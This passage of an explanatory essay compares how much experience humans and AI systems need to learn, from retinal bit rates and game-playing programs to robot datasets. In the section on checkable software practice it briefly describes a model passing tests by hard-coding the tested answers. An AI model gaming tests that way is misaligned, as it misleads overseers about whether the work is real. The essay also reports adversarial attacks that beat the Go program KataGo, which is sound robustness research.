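| Visual data to text | 57 to 1 | about 170 to 1 | about 4 to 1 |

Knoche also gives a ratio of 15 to one. Storing a token takes two bytes, but text is fairly predictable, and he estimates that a token carries only about 4 bits of new information. That reduces the text to 20 terabytes. With his corrected figures, a child of four has taken in about 86 terabytes, almost the same as the stored size of the whole text collection.

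These numbers depend heavily on applying guinea-pig measurements to people. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, a review of such measurements, lists averages of 21 and 13 bits a second for two groups of guinea-pig cells, but only about 2 to 3 for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots. If every human fibre carried as much as the fastest group, a twelve-year-old's total would be about 630 terabytes. At the slowest rate, it would be about 55 terabytes, less than the text.

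### Why bits are a poor measure

A larger problem is that the answer depends on where in the visual system one measures. *The restless brain* estimates that 10 billion bits a second reach the retina, about a million leave it, and 10,000 arrive at the layer of the visual cortex that receives the signal. Estimates for what people consciously see are 100 bits a second or less. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (2026) explains a figure of 1.6 billion bits a second for an earlier stage, where the 6 million colour-sensitive cells of one eye each produce about 270 bits a second.

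The lowest figure concerns what people do with the information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the speed of human thought and behaviour at about 10 bits a second, and illustrates it with the game of Twenty Questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one item from about a million. If the guesser usually wins, the other player must have chosen from about a million things in the few seconds allowed, and that choice amounts to 20 bits.

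The table multiplies each rate by 200 million waking seconds.

| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Total by age 12 | Relative to 80 terabytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina | 10 billion | 250 petabytes | about 3,100 times |
| Colour-sensitive cells of one eye | 1.6 billion | 40 petabytes | 500 times |
| Optic nerve, from Koch and colleagues | 10 million | 250 terabytes | about 3 times |
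| Optic nerve, from *The restless brain* | 1 million | 25 terabytes | about a third |
| Input to the visual cortex | 10,000 | 250 gigabytes | 1/320 |
| Conscious sight | 100 | 2.5 gigabytes | 1/32,000 |
| Thought and behaviour | 10 | 250 megabytes | 1/320,000 |

The totals differ by a factor of a billion, and none is obviously the right one to compare with text. A child who spends an hour watching leaves move outside a classroom window receives about 5 gigabytes through the optic nerves, more than seven times the capacity of her genome, and may learn almost nothing. She can learn something useful from the sentence "those berries are poisonous", which takes up fewer than 30 bytes. Text also contains only what people chose to write down after seeing and thinking about something, so it has already passed through the narrowest stage in the table.

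This explains why Patel and Knoche disagree so widely about how much data a child takes in. If Patel's 100 billion sensory tokens cover 18 years of waking life, the child receives about 260 a second. Knoche thinks the child's stream plausibly matches or exceeds a leading model's training data. To do so by age 12, the child would have to take in 200,000 tokens a second. His estimate of the retina's output is high enough to reach that rate if every 16 bits count as a token, but nobody has shown that a child learns from the stream at close to that resolution.

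A count of bits also doesn't show that a child chooses much of what she experiences. A baby who keeps dropping a spoon learns about gravity, sound and how her parents react, and she can repeat the test when the result surprises her. Most language models learn first from text that somebody else has collected. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the writer Gwern, grants that choosing one's own examples could in theory be efficient enough to explain the whole gap, but notes that what children actually choose to explore doesn't seem especially informative.

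### Blind and deafblind people

Byrnes, replying to Knoche, objects that if the quantity of sensory data made people intelligent, people who lack sight or hearing would be at a severe disadvantage. He says that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, and that sight and hearing together make up more than 99.5%. Yet he thinks people who are blind from birth, and deafblind people, are just as capable as others, except at tasks that depend directly on the missing sense. Patel makes the same objection, and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

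By Byrnes's percentages, a blind twelve-year-old has received about 3 terabytes through the other senses, and a deafblind one about 1.5. The text collection would then be about 27 times the blind child's total and 53 times the deafblind child's, instead of a quarter of the usual total. However, Byrnes gave the percentages from memory and called the method of calculation controversial. Knoche guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of one's own movements might together supply as much data as sight. In that case, a blind child would still receive about half the usual total, and the comparison would be much weaker evidence.

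The claim about ability also needs qualification. According to Gwern's essay, deaf or blind people do much worse on language tasks, but their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, is often normal. Patel also does not count signs, although a deaf child in a family that signs all day may take in a great deal of language.

Even so, the objection seriously weakens LeCun's argument, because a child can evidently lose most of the bits and still learn to reason. It is less of a problem for the view that earlier experience matters. A blind child can learn by touch that objects have edges, stay where she leaves them and fall when she lets go. Sight would have taught her many of the same things over and over, so she loses much less knowledge than data. Other people can also tell her about what she cannot see. If much smaller amounts of sensory data are enough, more of children's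 learning should be attributed to what blind and sighted children share, including their genes, their ability to act on the world, and people who teach them.

### How slow training can produce a fast learner

Engineers can also give a machine earlier learning. One method is to train a network on a very large number of tasks, letting it attempt each one several times in a row while keeping its memory of previous attempts. Over billions of steps, training slowly adjusts the parameters towards whatever earns the most reward. A network does better on later attempts at a task if it uses the first to find out how the task works, so training gradually builds this habit into the policy. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the network can still learn a new task within minutes by using its memory. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, and it has the same structure as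 Zador's two loops.

DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) tested the method on a large scale with an agent called AdA. AdA moves through simulated 3D rooms, which it sees in first person. Each task has a goal, a layout, some objects, and rules for what happens when certain objects meet. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube might replace them both. Some or all of the rules are often hidden, so the player has to discover them by trying combinations, and a wrong combination can destroy an object that the goal requires.

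The team built a pool of 25 billion tasks by combining 50,000 layouts with 500,000 games. During training, AdA had up to six attempts at a task, each lasting between 10 and 40 seconds. The room was reset between attempts, but AdA kept its memory. Most tasks would have been too easy or too hard to teach it anything, so training focused on those at the edge of its ability. This selection, the variety of tasks and the type of memory all made a clear difference. Agents did better with the full pool than with one of 200 million tasks, and agents with a simpler memory that could not look back at particular earlier moments failed to adapt.

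AdA trained for 100 billion steps. The simulation runs at 30 frames a second and the agent acts on every fourth frame, which makes this about 420 years of play. The DeepMind paper sometimes uses "steps" and "frames" interchangeably, and if the figure refers to frames, the total is about 106 years. A twenty-year-old brings about 117,000 waking hours of experience to the game, while AdA had played for between 0.9 and 3.7 million hours, or 8 to 32 times as long. AdA also spent its first four billion steps learning partly from a smaller agent, which had also been trained.

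The researchers then gave AdA and a group of human players 30 new hand-designed tasks. The people had already practised with the controls. Both improved over repeated attempts, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the human players' scores, especially over the first few attempts. Thirteen attempts at the longest task take less than nine minutes. On one task, AdA spent its first attempts trying different pairs of objects, then repeated the combination that worked and found quicker routes to it. By the eighth attempt, it scored almost as well as a version with extra training on those same tasks.

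The comparison with people is less exact than the matching curves suggest. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. People could solve one task that required using an object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not, because this rarely came up in its training. AdA solved another task that the people could not, probably because it required very precise control. The 30 tasks were new, but they used the same kinds of objects and rules as the 25 billion in the pool. AdA therefore had centuries of practice in that world, whereas the people relied mainly on experience from outside it.

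AdA shows that a machine with the right earlier learning can adapt about as quickly as a person, at least within a familiar kind of world. This supports Knoche's view that slow learning from scratch is not a permanent feature of neural networks. But AdA doesn't show that a machine can acquire its earlier learning from as little experience as a child does.

### In-context learning in language models

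Language models go through a similar process without repeatedly attempting tasks. A document usually has patterns of its own, such as an invented notation or a writer's habits, and a model that works these out from the beginning of the text will predict the rest better. Pretraining on enough documents therefore favours parameters that can pick up a new pattern from the input. Knoche gives the example of a leading model that can use an unfamiliar notation correctly after reading one instance of it, or follow a company's coding conventions within a single session.

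He also describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026) that separates this ability from knowledge of language. Before ordinary training, they had a model predict patterns on a grid, where each sequence followed a different, randomly chosen rule. The patterns contained no words or facts, so the model could predict them well only by inferring each rule from the earlier part of the sequence. After about 160 million tokens of these patterns, the model learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one trained from scratch. Ten times as much preliminary training on web text helped less. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. A useful prior can be quite abstract, which makes it more plausible that a small genome could supply one.

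A speed-up of 1.6 times is still far smaller than the ratios that this view is meant to explain. A model also needs 2.5 to 5 billion tokens to develop the ability to learn in context, which is 12 to 25 times Patel's total for a person.

What a machine learns this way is also temporary. AdA's memory clears at the end of each episode, so if it met the same puzzle in a later episode, it would have to rediscover the hidden rules. A language model loses what it learns during a session unless someone saves it as text for the next one. A person who has worked out a puzzle can usually remember the solution and build on it.

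## The view that fast simulated practice makes up the difference

Developers can copy a trained program's parameters, and with them its skill, in minutes, whereas a person has to teach a skill to others. Supporters of the third view therefore think the amount of experience a machine needs matters little, as long as simulated practice is cheap and fast. Their best evidence comes from games.

### Learning by self-play

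Most of the famous game-playing programs learned through self-play, in which a program's opponent is a copy of itself. AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to DeepMind (2018), it started each game untrained and played at random. Training then repeats a cycle:

1. The program plays many games against itself, using its current policy for both sides.
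2. The rules determine who won each game.
3. The program adjusts its parameters to make moves that led to wins more likely.
4. The updated policy takes over both sides, and the cycle starts again.

AlphaZero also looks ahead before it moves. Its search favours moves that it has rarely explored, that its network rates as likely, and that lead to promising positions (Silver et al., 2018). The move chosen by the search is usually better than the network's first suggestion, so the network trains to predict both the result of the search and the winner of the game.

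In the first games, a lucky capture may decide who wins, and the program can learn from that because its opponent is equally bad. Both sides improve together, so the program always has an opponent of about its own strength.

Games suit self-play because a computer can simulate their rules exactly. A bishop moves in the computer just as it does on a wooden board, so a program's practice games work the same way as real matches. The rules also determine who won, so nobody has to judge how well the program did. Driving has neither advantage, since a simulated road only approximates a real one and people may disagree about whether a cautious driver did well.

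Self-play can still go wrong. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, warn that a program may cycle through the same strategies when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If it plays only its latest version, it can keep switching among the three and forget how to beat the one it just abandoned. Developers therefore save older versions and use them as opponents.

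### From checkers to Dota 2

In 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM reported an early success in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. He found that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of playing time to play better than the person who had programmed it. Samuel supplied the rules and a list of features that might matter, and the program worked out how much weight to give each one. It therefore started with useful prior knowledge, and it only had to outplay Samuel, not a champion.

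In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by self-play. Later versions trained on about 1.5 million games and came close to the best human players. At ten minutes a game, a person would need 250,000 hours to play that many, or nearly 29 years without a break. The dice probably helped the network learn, because they lead even a poor player into a wide variety of positions.

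AlphaZero trained for nine hours on chess, twelve on shogi and 13 days on Go. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours. Byrnes puts its practice at 40 million games, which fits the other figures for chess. VentureBeat reports at least 700,000 training steps, each using 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion in total. If a chess game lasts 80 moves, 40 million games contain 3.2 billion positions, so AlphaZero would have trained on each position about once. A person who took an hour over each game would need 4,600 years to play them all. AlphaZero played them in nine hours, using more than 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

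The same design worked for all three games, but skill at one did not carry over to the others. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. Each new game therefore requires millions of new practice games, which is acceptable only as long as practice takes little time and computing power.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019, it beat the world champions in two straight games. OpenAI (2019) gives its total experience as about 45,000 years over ten months, at an average of 250 years a day. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that restarts and returns to earlier versions left only 180 days of actual training. At 250 years a day, 180 days come to 45,000 years, while ten full months would come to about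 75,000.

The speed came from the number of copies, as with Rudin's walking robots. Each game ran at about half real speed, because this let the team run slightly more than twice as many at once. At that speed, they would have needed about 180,000 simultaneous games to produce 250 years of play a day.

The total also depends on whether one counts a team's five heroes together or separately. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) gives 180 years of practice a day for an earlier version, or 900 if each hero counts separately. Counting that way would raise the 45,000-year total to 225,000.

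Some of this practice was unnecessary. The team changed the program or the game more than twenty times during the ten months, carrying the trained parameters over each time. They then trained a new program from scratch with the final design, which took two months and about a fifth of the computation. The new program won over 98% of its games against the original. If experience fell in proportion to computation, about 9,000 years would have been enough, but the team needed the first ten months to arrive at that design.

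Adding copies brings diminishing returns. Berner and colleagues found that, early in training, using eight times as much experience for each update made learning only about 2.5 times as fast. They suspected the benefit would grow as the program improved, but doubling the number of copies may not halve the run time.

### Two totals for AlphaStar

DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft II, a war game in which players build an economy and an army while most of the map is hidden. People cite two very different figures for how much experience it had, because the figures refer to different versions and measure different things.

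According to DeepMind's January 2019 post *AlphaStar*, each agent in a league of programs that trained against one another experienced up to 200 years of play during a 14-day run. HotHardware's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster* gives the same figure for the 44-day run that DeepMind reported in October, but that run was later and larger.

Knoche estimates the total game time for the October run from details that Vinyals and colleagues published. Twelve agents trained at the same time. Each processed about 50,000 steps a second but used every step twice, so only about 25,000 were new. One step covered about 0.369 seconds of the game.

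12 agents × 25,000 steps a second × 0.369 seconds × 44 days ≈ 13,300 years

That is about 1,100 years for each agent. The remaining difference from 200 years comes from the run lasting about three times as long and each agent gaining experience about 1.8 times as fast. The October agents each had 32 chips instead of 16, which may explain the faster rate.

One agent's 1,100 years of play is the better measure of how efficiently a single policy learned, because each agent updated its parameters only from its own games. But some of the other agents existed only to find weaknesses in the main ones, which would have had weaker practice without them. The total experience used to produce AlphaStar therefore includes the whole league's 13,300 years.

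Even the January matches involved more than one agent's practice. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* notes that two professionals faced 11 agents, a different one in each game, so neither player could study an opponent and try again. The professionals lost the first ten games, and one of them won the last, against a prototype that had trained for only seven days.

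AlphaStar also relied on human experience. Before any self-play, it learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games, or about 18.5 years of play at ten minutes a game. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues rated agents on a scale where a player that never acts scores zero. An agent trained without human data reached 149, while one that made full use of human games reached 1,540. Human data helped because a beginner who tries building aircraft does worse at first than one who sticks to ground troops, and random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of correct actions needed to make aircraft effective.

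### The record in one table

People have studied practice in chess more closely than in most games. Gobet and Campitelli (2007) found that players took about 11,000 hours on average to reach master level, though one needed only about 3,000 and another more than 23,000. In The Verge Today's *Openai dota 2 bot ai five 5v5 matches*, Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggests that becoming a Dota 2 professional takes 12,000 to 20,000 hours. Knoche says that a person can become competitive at StarCraft II in well under a year of play (8,760 hours). The Dota 2 and StarCraft II figures are rough guesses.

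The table assumes ten minutes for a game of backgammon and an hour for a game of chess. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Program | Experience | Run time | Speed-up factor | A strong human player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program | 8–10 hours | 8–10 hours | 1, at the machine's own pace | — |
| TD-Gammon | 1.5 million games, about 29 years | — | — | — |
| AlphaZero, chess | 40 million games, about 4,600 years | 9 hours | about 4.4 million | about 11,000 hours |
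| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years | 180 days of training within 10 months | about 91,000 | 12,000–20,000 hours |
| AlphaStar, January 2019, one agent | up to 200 years | 14 days | about 5,200 | under 8,760 hours |
| AlphaStar, October 2019, one agent | about 1,100 years | 44 days | about 9,200 | under 8,760 hours |
| AlphaStar, October 2019, whole league | about 13,300 years | 44 days | about 111,000 | under 8,760 hours |

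OpenAI Five had about 394 million hours of experience, 20,000 to 33,000 times as much as Brockman thinks a professional needs. A person practising eight hours a day would take four to seven years to reach Brockman's figure. OpenAI Five trained for only ten months, so it reached a professional level sooner despite learning far less efficiently.

This supports the third view for games, but what the programs achieved had limits. OpenAI Five used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and it bought items according to hand-written rules. The team also tried to train it on 25 heroes. It reached about the 95th percentile of players with them but was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the final, so the team had to limit what it practised, even with 250 years of simulated play a day.

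### The argument from copying

So far the comparison has been between one program and one person, but inefficient training is much easier to justify when many copies of the program can use what it learned.

Suppose that educating a person for a job costs $100,000 and training a model to do the same job costs 1,000 times as much, or $100 million. If a million copies of the model do the job, training costs $100 per copy. Training the model is cheaper per worker than educating people as long as there are more than 1,000 copies.

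Each copy also costs money to run. Knoche argues that the cost can easily be well below a person's salary, and that models could automate jobs quickly even if they always needed 100 times as much data as people. He expects people to keep an advantage where the full cost of automating a job exceeds the wages it pays and the work changes faster than developers can retrain a model.

The number of copies matters as much as the price. If only 50 people in the world do a certain kind of repair, and a copy of the model replaces each of them, the same $100 million comes to $2 million per copy, 20 times the cost of educating a person. The argument therefore works best for common jobs. Training a model in a skill that only one small firm needs for its own unusual machines may never pay for itself, unless the model can learn the skill from a few examples.

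Patel accepts the argument from copying. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he imagines a person who had to read every public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to become a competent developer. Nobody would pay to train her, because she would spend much of her life studying and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can do that reading quickly and then work in a vast number of sessions.

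Patel does not extend this view to jobs that regularly present problems far from anything in the training data. Developers can prepare a model for common tasks, but not for problems nobody has thought of. He counts software engineering among these jobs, and says he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote.

He says AI companies hope to get round this limit by first automating AI research and then having the automated researchers find a more efficient way to learn. He leaves open whether systems that learn so inefficiently could solve that problem. Copying a model lowers the cost of a skill it already has, but a million copies of a model that cannot do a piece of research may all fail in the same way.

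### Practice that software can check

Language models can now practise some kinds of work much as AlphaZero practised chess. In a typical software exercise, the model receives a copy of a faulty program. It edits files and runs commands, then submits a repair, and automatic tests check whether it works. Patel describes this as a way to make training data, because the model learns to predict the successful attempts much as it learned to predict text.

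Software shares some of the advantages of games. The model works with real code, so a command usually has the same effect in training as in later use. Results are also easy to check, which, according to Knoche, is why companies have concentrated this kind of training on areas such as mathematics and programming.

But tests are a less reliable measure of success than the rules of chess, under which checkmate is always a win. Suppose the exercise is to write a function that converts dates between two calendars, and the tests try only five dates. A model could pass by writing a function that only stores those five answers, and training would reward this as much as a real solution.

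Software exercises also lack the improving opponent that makes self-play harder as the model gets better. Once a model can repair a faulty program every time, it has little more to learn from that exercise. Companies therefore have to keep producing harder exercises, along with the expert examples that the model learns from first.

Some checks are slow as well. If an exercise asks for a better way to train a neural network, testing an answer might take two days. A company could run a thousand tests at once, but would still wait two days for the first result. The delay can do harm if the model keeps learning from other exercises in the meantime. Berner and colleagues at first waited for whole games to finish before using them, so some of the experience was several hours old. By then the policy had changed so much that updates from it were often useless or harmful, so the team switched to sending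 in about half a minute of play at a time.

### The "Era of Experience"

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, extend the case beyond games and code. They argue that imitating people will not take AI much further in fields such as mathematics and science, because models have already used much of the best human data. They expect future systems to learn mainly from their own experience, which grows as the systems act and improves as they become more capable.

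One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a language a computer can check. It began with about 100,000 proofs from human mathematicians, then generated another 100 million by practicing with the checker.

Silver and Sutton do not expect simulators to supply all the experience a system needs. They describe an earlier period in which programs mastered closed problems with precise rewards but could not go on to solve open-ended ones. They want systems that learn over months or years from the measured results of what they do. A health assistant, for example, might learn from a user's sleep and heart rate, and a teaching assistant from exam results.

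This proposal keeps the advantage of copying but gives up much of the speed. If an assistant recommends a new exercise routine and its effect takes three months to appear, a faster computer can't shorten the wait. A million users can try a million variations in those three months, but a plan that needs four rounds of trial and correction still takes a year. The proposal also depends on choosing good measurements. An assistant rewarded for lowering users' resting heart rates might learn to recommend more exercise than an injured user should do.

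### Strong programs with simple weaknesses

The Go-playing program KataGo shows that even enormous amounts of practice can fail to teach a program something simple. KataGo learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero, and at full strength it plays better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat the new program.

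The attacker's most effective trick is to let KataGo surround a small group of stones, then gradually surround the ring of stones that KataGo has formed. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late. Human experts have learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. It also works against other leading Go programs.

Self-play probably gave KataGo little practice with such positions, because both sides learned to play well and the trick loses against sound play. Millions more games between good players might add very few examples. The programs in the table could have similar gaps. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public over four days, though opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Still, 29 teams beat it a total of 42 times, so at least one team won more than once. AlphaStar played its ranked games anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues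 say these games did not directly measure how well it would resist opponents who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

Supporters of fast practice can reply that the programs practised against the wrong opponents. AlphaStar's league already included agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents, and developers could train such agents for Go. Once they had fixed a weakness, they could send the new parameters to every copy of the program, whereas human players would each have to learn about the weakness.

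Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this reply in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained Go AIs on hand-made examples of the trap, trained them over repeated rounds against new attackers, and tried a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none held up against newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

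The attackers also needed a lot of practice to find these weaknesses, so an ordinary opponent is unlikely to find one by chance. That may be good enough for a game, but it is less reassuring for a program that many people have a reason to attack, because a trick that works on one copy will usually work on all of them. A person who loses a ring of stones this way will probably watch for it in the next game, but KataGo's parameters do not change between games, so it can lose the same way again until its developers retrain it.

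## The view that the physical world sets the pace

A chess program can finish a game in a fraction of a second because the board exists only inside the computer. A robot learning to fold real towels has to wait for the cloth to fall, and faster chips don't shorten that wait. Robot developers also have less existing data to start from. Language-model companies began with a huge stock of text that people had already written, but hardly anyone had been recording what hands and motors do.

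The best-known estimate supporting this view comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest collection of recordings from remotely controlled robots totaled about one year.

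### Where the 100,000 years come from

Goldberg cites commonly accepted conversion rates but doesn't list them. In an interview, The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he describes the figure as reading time for text alone. That version is easy to rebuild for someone who reads 250 words a minute, day and night:

100,000 years × 525,600 minutes a year × 250 words a minute ≈ 13 trillion words

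That is about 17.5 trillion tokens. Potter (2026) says in *How to Train Your Robot* that the biggest models train on tens of trillions, so the estimate is reasonable and perhaps a little low. But the estimate depends on the model. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, trained on about 300 billion tokens, which the same reader would finish in 1,700 years.

Robot data has to pair video with the motor commands that produced each movement. The usual way to record it is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer stores the position of every joint. Eight hours of teleoperation produces eight hours of data. Goldberg doesn't name the one-year dataset, but *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists about 10,000 hours of data for π0, a model from the startup Physical Intelligence, which is slightly more than the 8,760 hours in a year. The gap is similar when measured in tokens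 instead of time. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) puts Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of robot recordings, at about 1/200,000 of the text in a large language model's training data.

Goldberg says that at current rates a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years to arrive. He doesn't expect it to take that long, and much of his article is about how to collect data faster.

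### Learning from robots at work

Goldberg argues that simulation works for walking but is unreliable for handling objects. He says YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but recovering the exact motion of fingers from a flat image is very hard. He proposes instead to collect data from robots that are already doing paid work.

Since general-purpose robots don't exist yet, a company would start with a narrow job, such as sorting parcels, in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings mostly stay the same. Its engineers would combine learned components with conventional ones, such as software that calculates an arm's path from geometry. They can test and repair the conventional components one at a time, which helps make the robot reliable enough for a customer to buy. The robot records data as it works, and the company uses the data to improve its performance, then moves on to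 a related skill. Goldberg calls this a data flywheel.

His main examples are Waymo and Ambi Robotics, a parcel-sorting company that he co-founded. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in when they do. Over four years, the machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, or about 193,000 hours. That is far more than the one-year teleoperation dataset, but it covers a much narrower range of tasks. At five and a half years of data per calendar year, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years, so the plan depends on much larger fleets. Waymo already has such a fleet, and its 270 million autonomous miles come to about 1,000 years of driving at 30 miles an hour.

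### Sharing the years among many robots

A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours. Working 16 hours a day, 10,000 robots would record 58.4 million hours a year and reach the total in 15 years. With 100,000 robots, it would take 18 months. Teleoperating the smaller fleet would require about 29,000 full-time operators, each working 2,000 hours a year. This would be a very large project, but countries and big companies have staffed larger ones.

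*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a post on the robotics blog It Can Think, makes a similar calculation with a smaller target of 2 trillion useful tokens, the amount of text used to train Meta's Llama 2. It assumes that a robot's camera produces ten frames a second, and counts each frame as one useful token because successive frames are so alike. At that rate, one robot would have to record without stopping for about 6,300 years. The post multiplies this by ten to allow for downtime and useless footage, and rounds up to 70,000 years.

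It then divides by 1,000 robots, by ten for simulated data and by ten again for video of people, which leaves 0.7 years. The last two steps shorten the time too much. If each year of robot data comes with ten simulated years and ten years of video, the total is 21 years, not 100, so the project would take a little over three years. That estimate still assumes that an hour of video is as useful as an hour on the robot. The blog estimates that running 1,000 robots for a year on suitably varied tasks would cost about a billion dollars.

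Varied data is harder to collect than a large amount of data. According to the same blog, factories had more than four million industrial robots in 2023. If all of them ran around the clock and saved their data, they would record 876 million hours in about nine days. But most of those hours would show arms repeating the same few movements in the same places, and training on a million identical welds would not teach a robot to pick up a wine glass.

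### Whether robots need that much data

The 100,000-year figure is based on how much text developers found and used, and a robot may need far less data. By age 18, a person has been awake for about 105,000 hours and can cook, carry a sleeping child and change a light bulb. Goldberg's total is more than 8,000 times as long. However, in the interview that The Robot Report published, he said he expects robots to need much more data than language models because physical work is more complex.

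*Science Robotics* published the opposing case in the same issue as Goldberg's editorial. In *Data will solve robotics and automation*, Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) record a debate that Goldberg moderated in Atlanta in May 2025. The organisers assigned the speakers their sides, and Grassmann (2025) notes in *Will Data Solve Robotics?* that all six held more moderate views than the ones they argued.

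Daniela Rus of MIT argued for relying on data, saying that equations describe controlled settings well but fail outside them. Nobody can write down the physics of a laundry basket in enough detail to program a robot to empty it. Her laboratory puts sensors on volunteers while they cook to record their movements, fingertip pressure and gaze. Her colleague Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports that, as his team added demonstrations from more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech added that complex tasks need a lot of trial and error before anyone can build a good theory of them.

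The speakers on the other side doubted that more data would be enough. Frank Park of Seoul National University pointed out that a system can handle 99% of cases and still fail disastrously in the rest. Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland argued that only data with new information helps, so collecting more of everything is wasteful.

Goldberg agrees with the data side that learned systems will eventually surpass conventional engineering, but he disputes how soon. It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* supports the data side but predicts that human demonstrations will eventually run out, after which robots would have to improve through their own practice.

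Companies have since reported that robots need little data for each new task after broad pretraining. In November, NVIDIA presented GR00T 2, a model that predicts both the next seconds of video and the movements that will produce them. According to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026), it averaged 40% success on 50 tasks that the robot had never practised. One demonstration of each task raised this to 71%, and five, less than three minutes of robot data, raised it to 95%. But NVIDIA chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model passed 80% after five demonstrations, so the results are weak evidence about tasks in general.

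Generalist AI's *GEN-1* describes a model pretrained without robot data. After about an hour of robot data per task, it succeeded 99% of the time on a set of jobs such as folding boxes and packing phones. The company's previous model succeeded 64% of the time, and a version without pretraining 19%. These are the company's own figures for selected tasks, and the company says that other tasks fall short of 99%.

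If an hour per task were typical, a robot could learn 100,000 tasks from 100,000 hours of robot data, or about 11 years' worth. This is the best reason to think Goldberg's figure greatly overestimates how much robot data is necessary. But a robot that puts away 20 glasses a night with 95% success will fail with about one glass every night, and nobody has shown how much data it takes to remove the last few failures across thousands of household tasks.

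Some people in the industry still call for enormous amounts of data. Arian Sadeghi of Micro1 says robots probably need billions of hours, though he has an interest in a high figure because his company sells video of household chores to robot makers. Yang (2026), in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, reports that Micro1 receives more than 160,000 hours a month. At that rate, one billion hours would take about 520 years. At a discussion reported in Huxiu's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), Peng Pai, co-founder of a Chinese robotics company, said that many such targets were converted from language-model token counts and that nobody can yet verify them. He argued that a vehicle may learn almost nothing from 100 kilometres on an empty road, while one plastic bag at a busy market junction can reveal a conflict between the readings from its laser sensor and its cameras.

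### The supply in late 2026

Open robot data remains scarce. Understanding AI, a newsletter, calls ABC-130K the largest open collection of robots performing tasks. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) reports that it has 134,806 recordings of 195 tasks, totaling 3,553 hours. Pooling older collections doesn't add much. *UniWAM* (2026) combines seven robot datasets and still has fewer than 5,000 hours.

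Companies have much more, especially if one counts recordings of people. Dyna Robotics (2026) says it pretrained its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of first-person video. Unidata, which sells a competing recording system, says the company Build AI has a million hours of factory footage. NVIDIA released 100,000 hours from an internal collection. O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, puts the full collection at a million hours.

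| Collection | What it records | Hours | Years, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K, open | Robots under human control | 3,553 | 0.4 |
| π0 | Robots | about 10,000 | 1.1 |
| LingBot-VLA | Robots | 20,000 | 2.3 |
| GR00T 2, robot part | Robots under human control | 23,500 | 2.7 |
| Ambi Robotics, by early 2025 | Robots sorting packages | about 193,000 | 22 |
| NVIDIA's Human-1M, open part | People | 100,000 | 11 |
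| GR00T 2, human part | People | 402,730 | 46 |
| GEN-1 | People wearing recording devices | over 500,000 | over 57 |
| DYNA-2 | People | over 1 million | over 114 |

Goldberg's 100,000 years is still about 37,000 times the amount of data from teleoperated robots. If video of people counts equally, the ratio falls to less than 900 to one. So how far the supply has caught up depends mostly on how much a robot can learn from watching a person.

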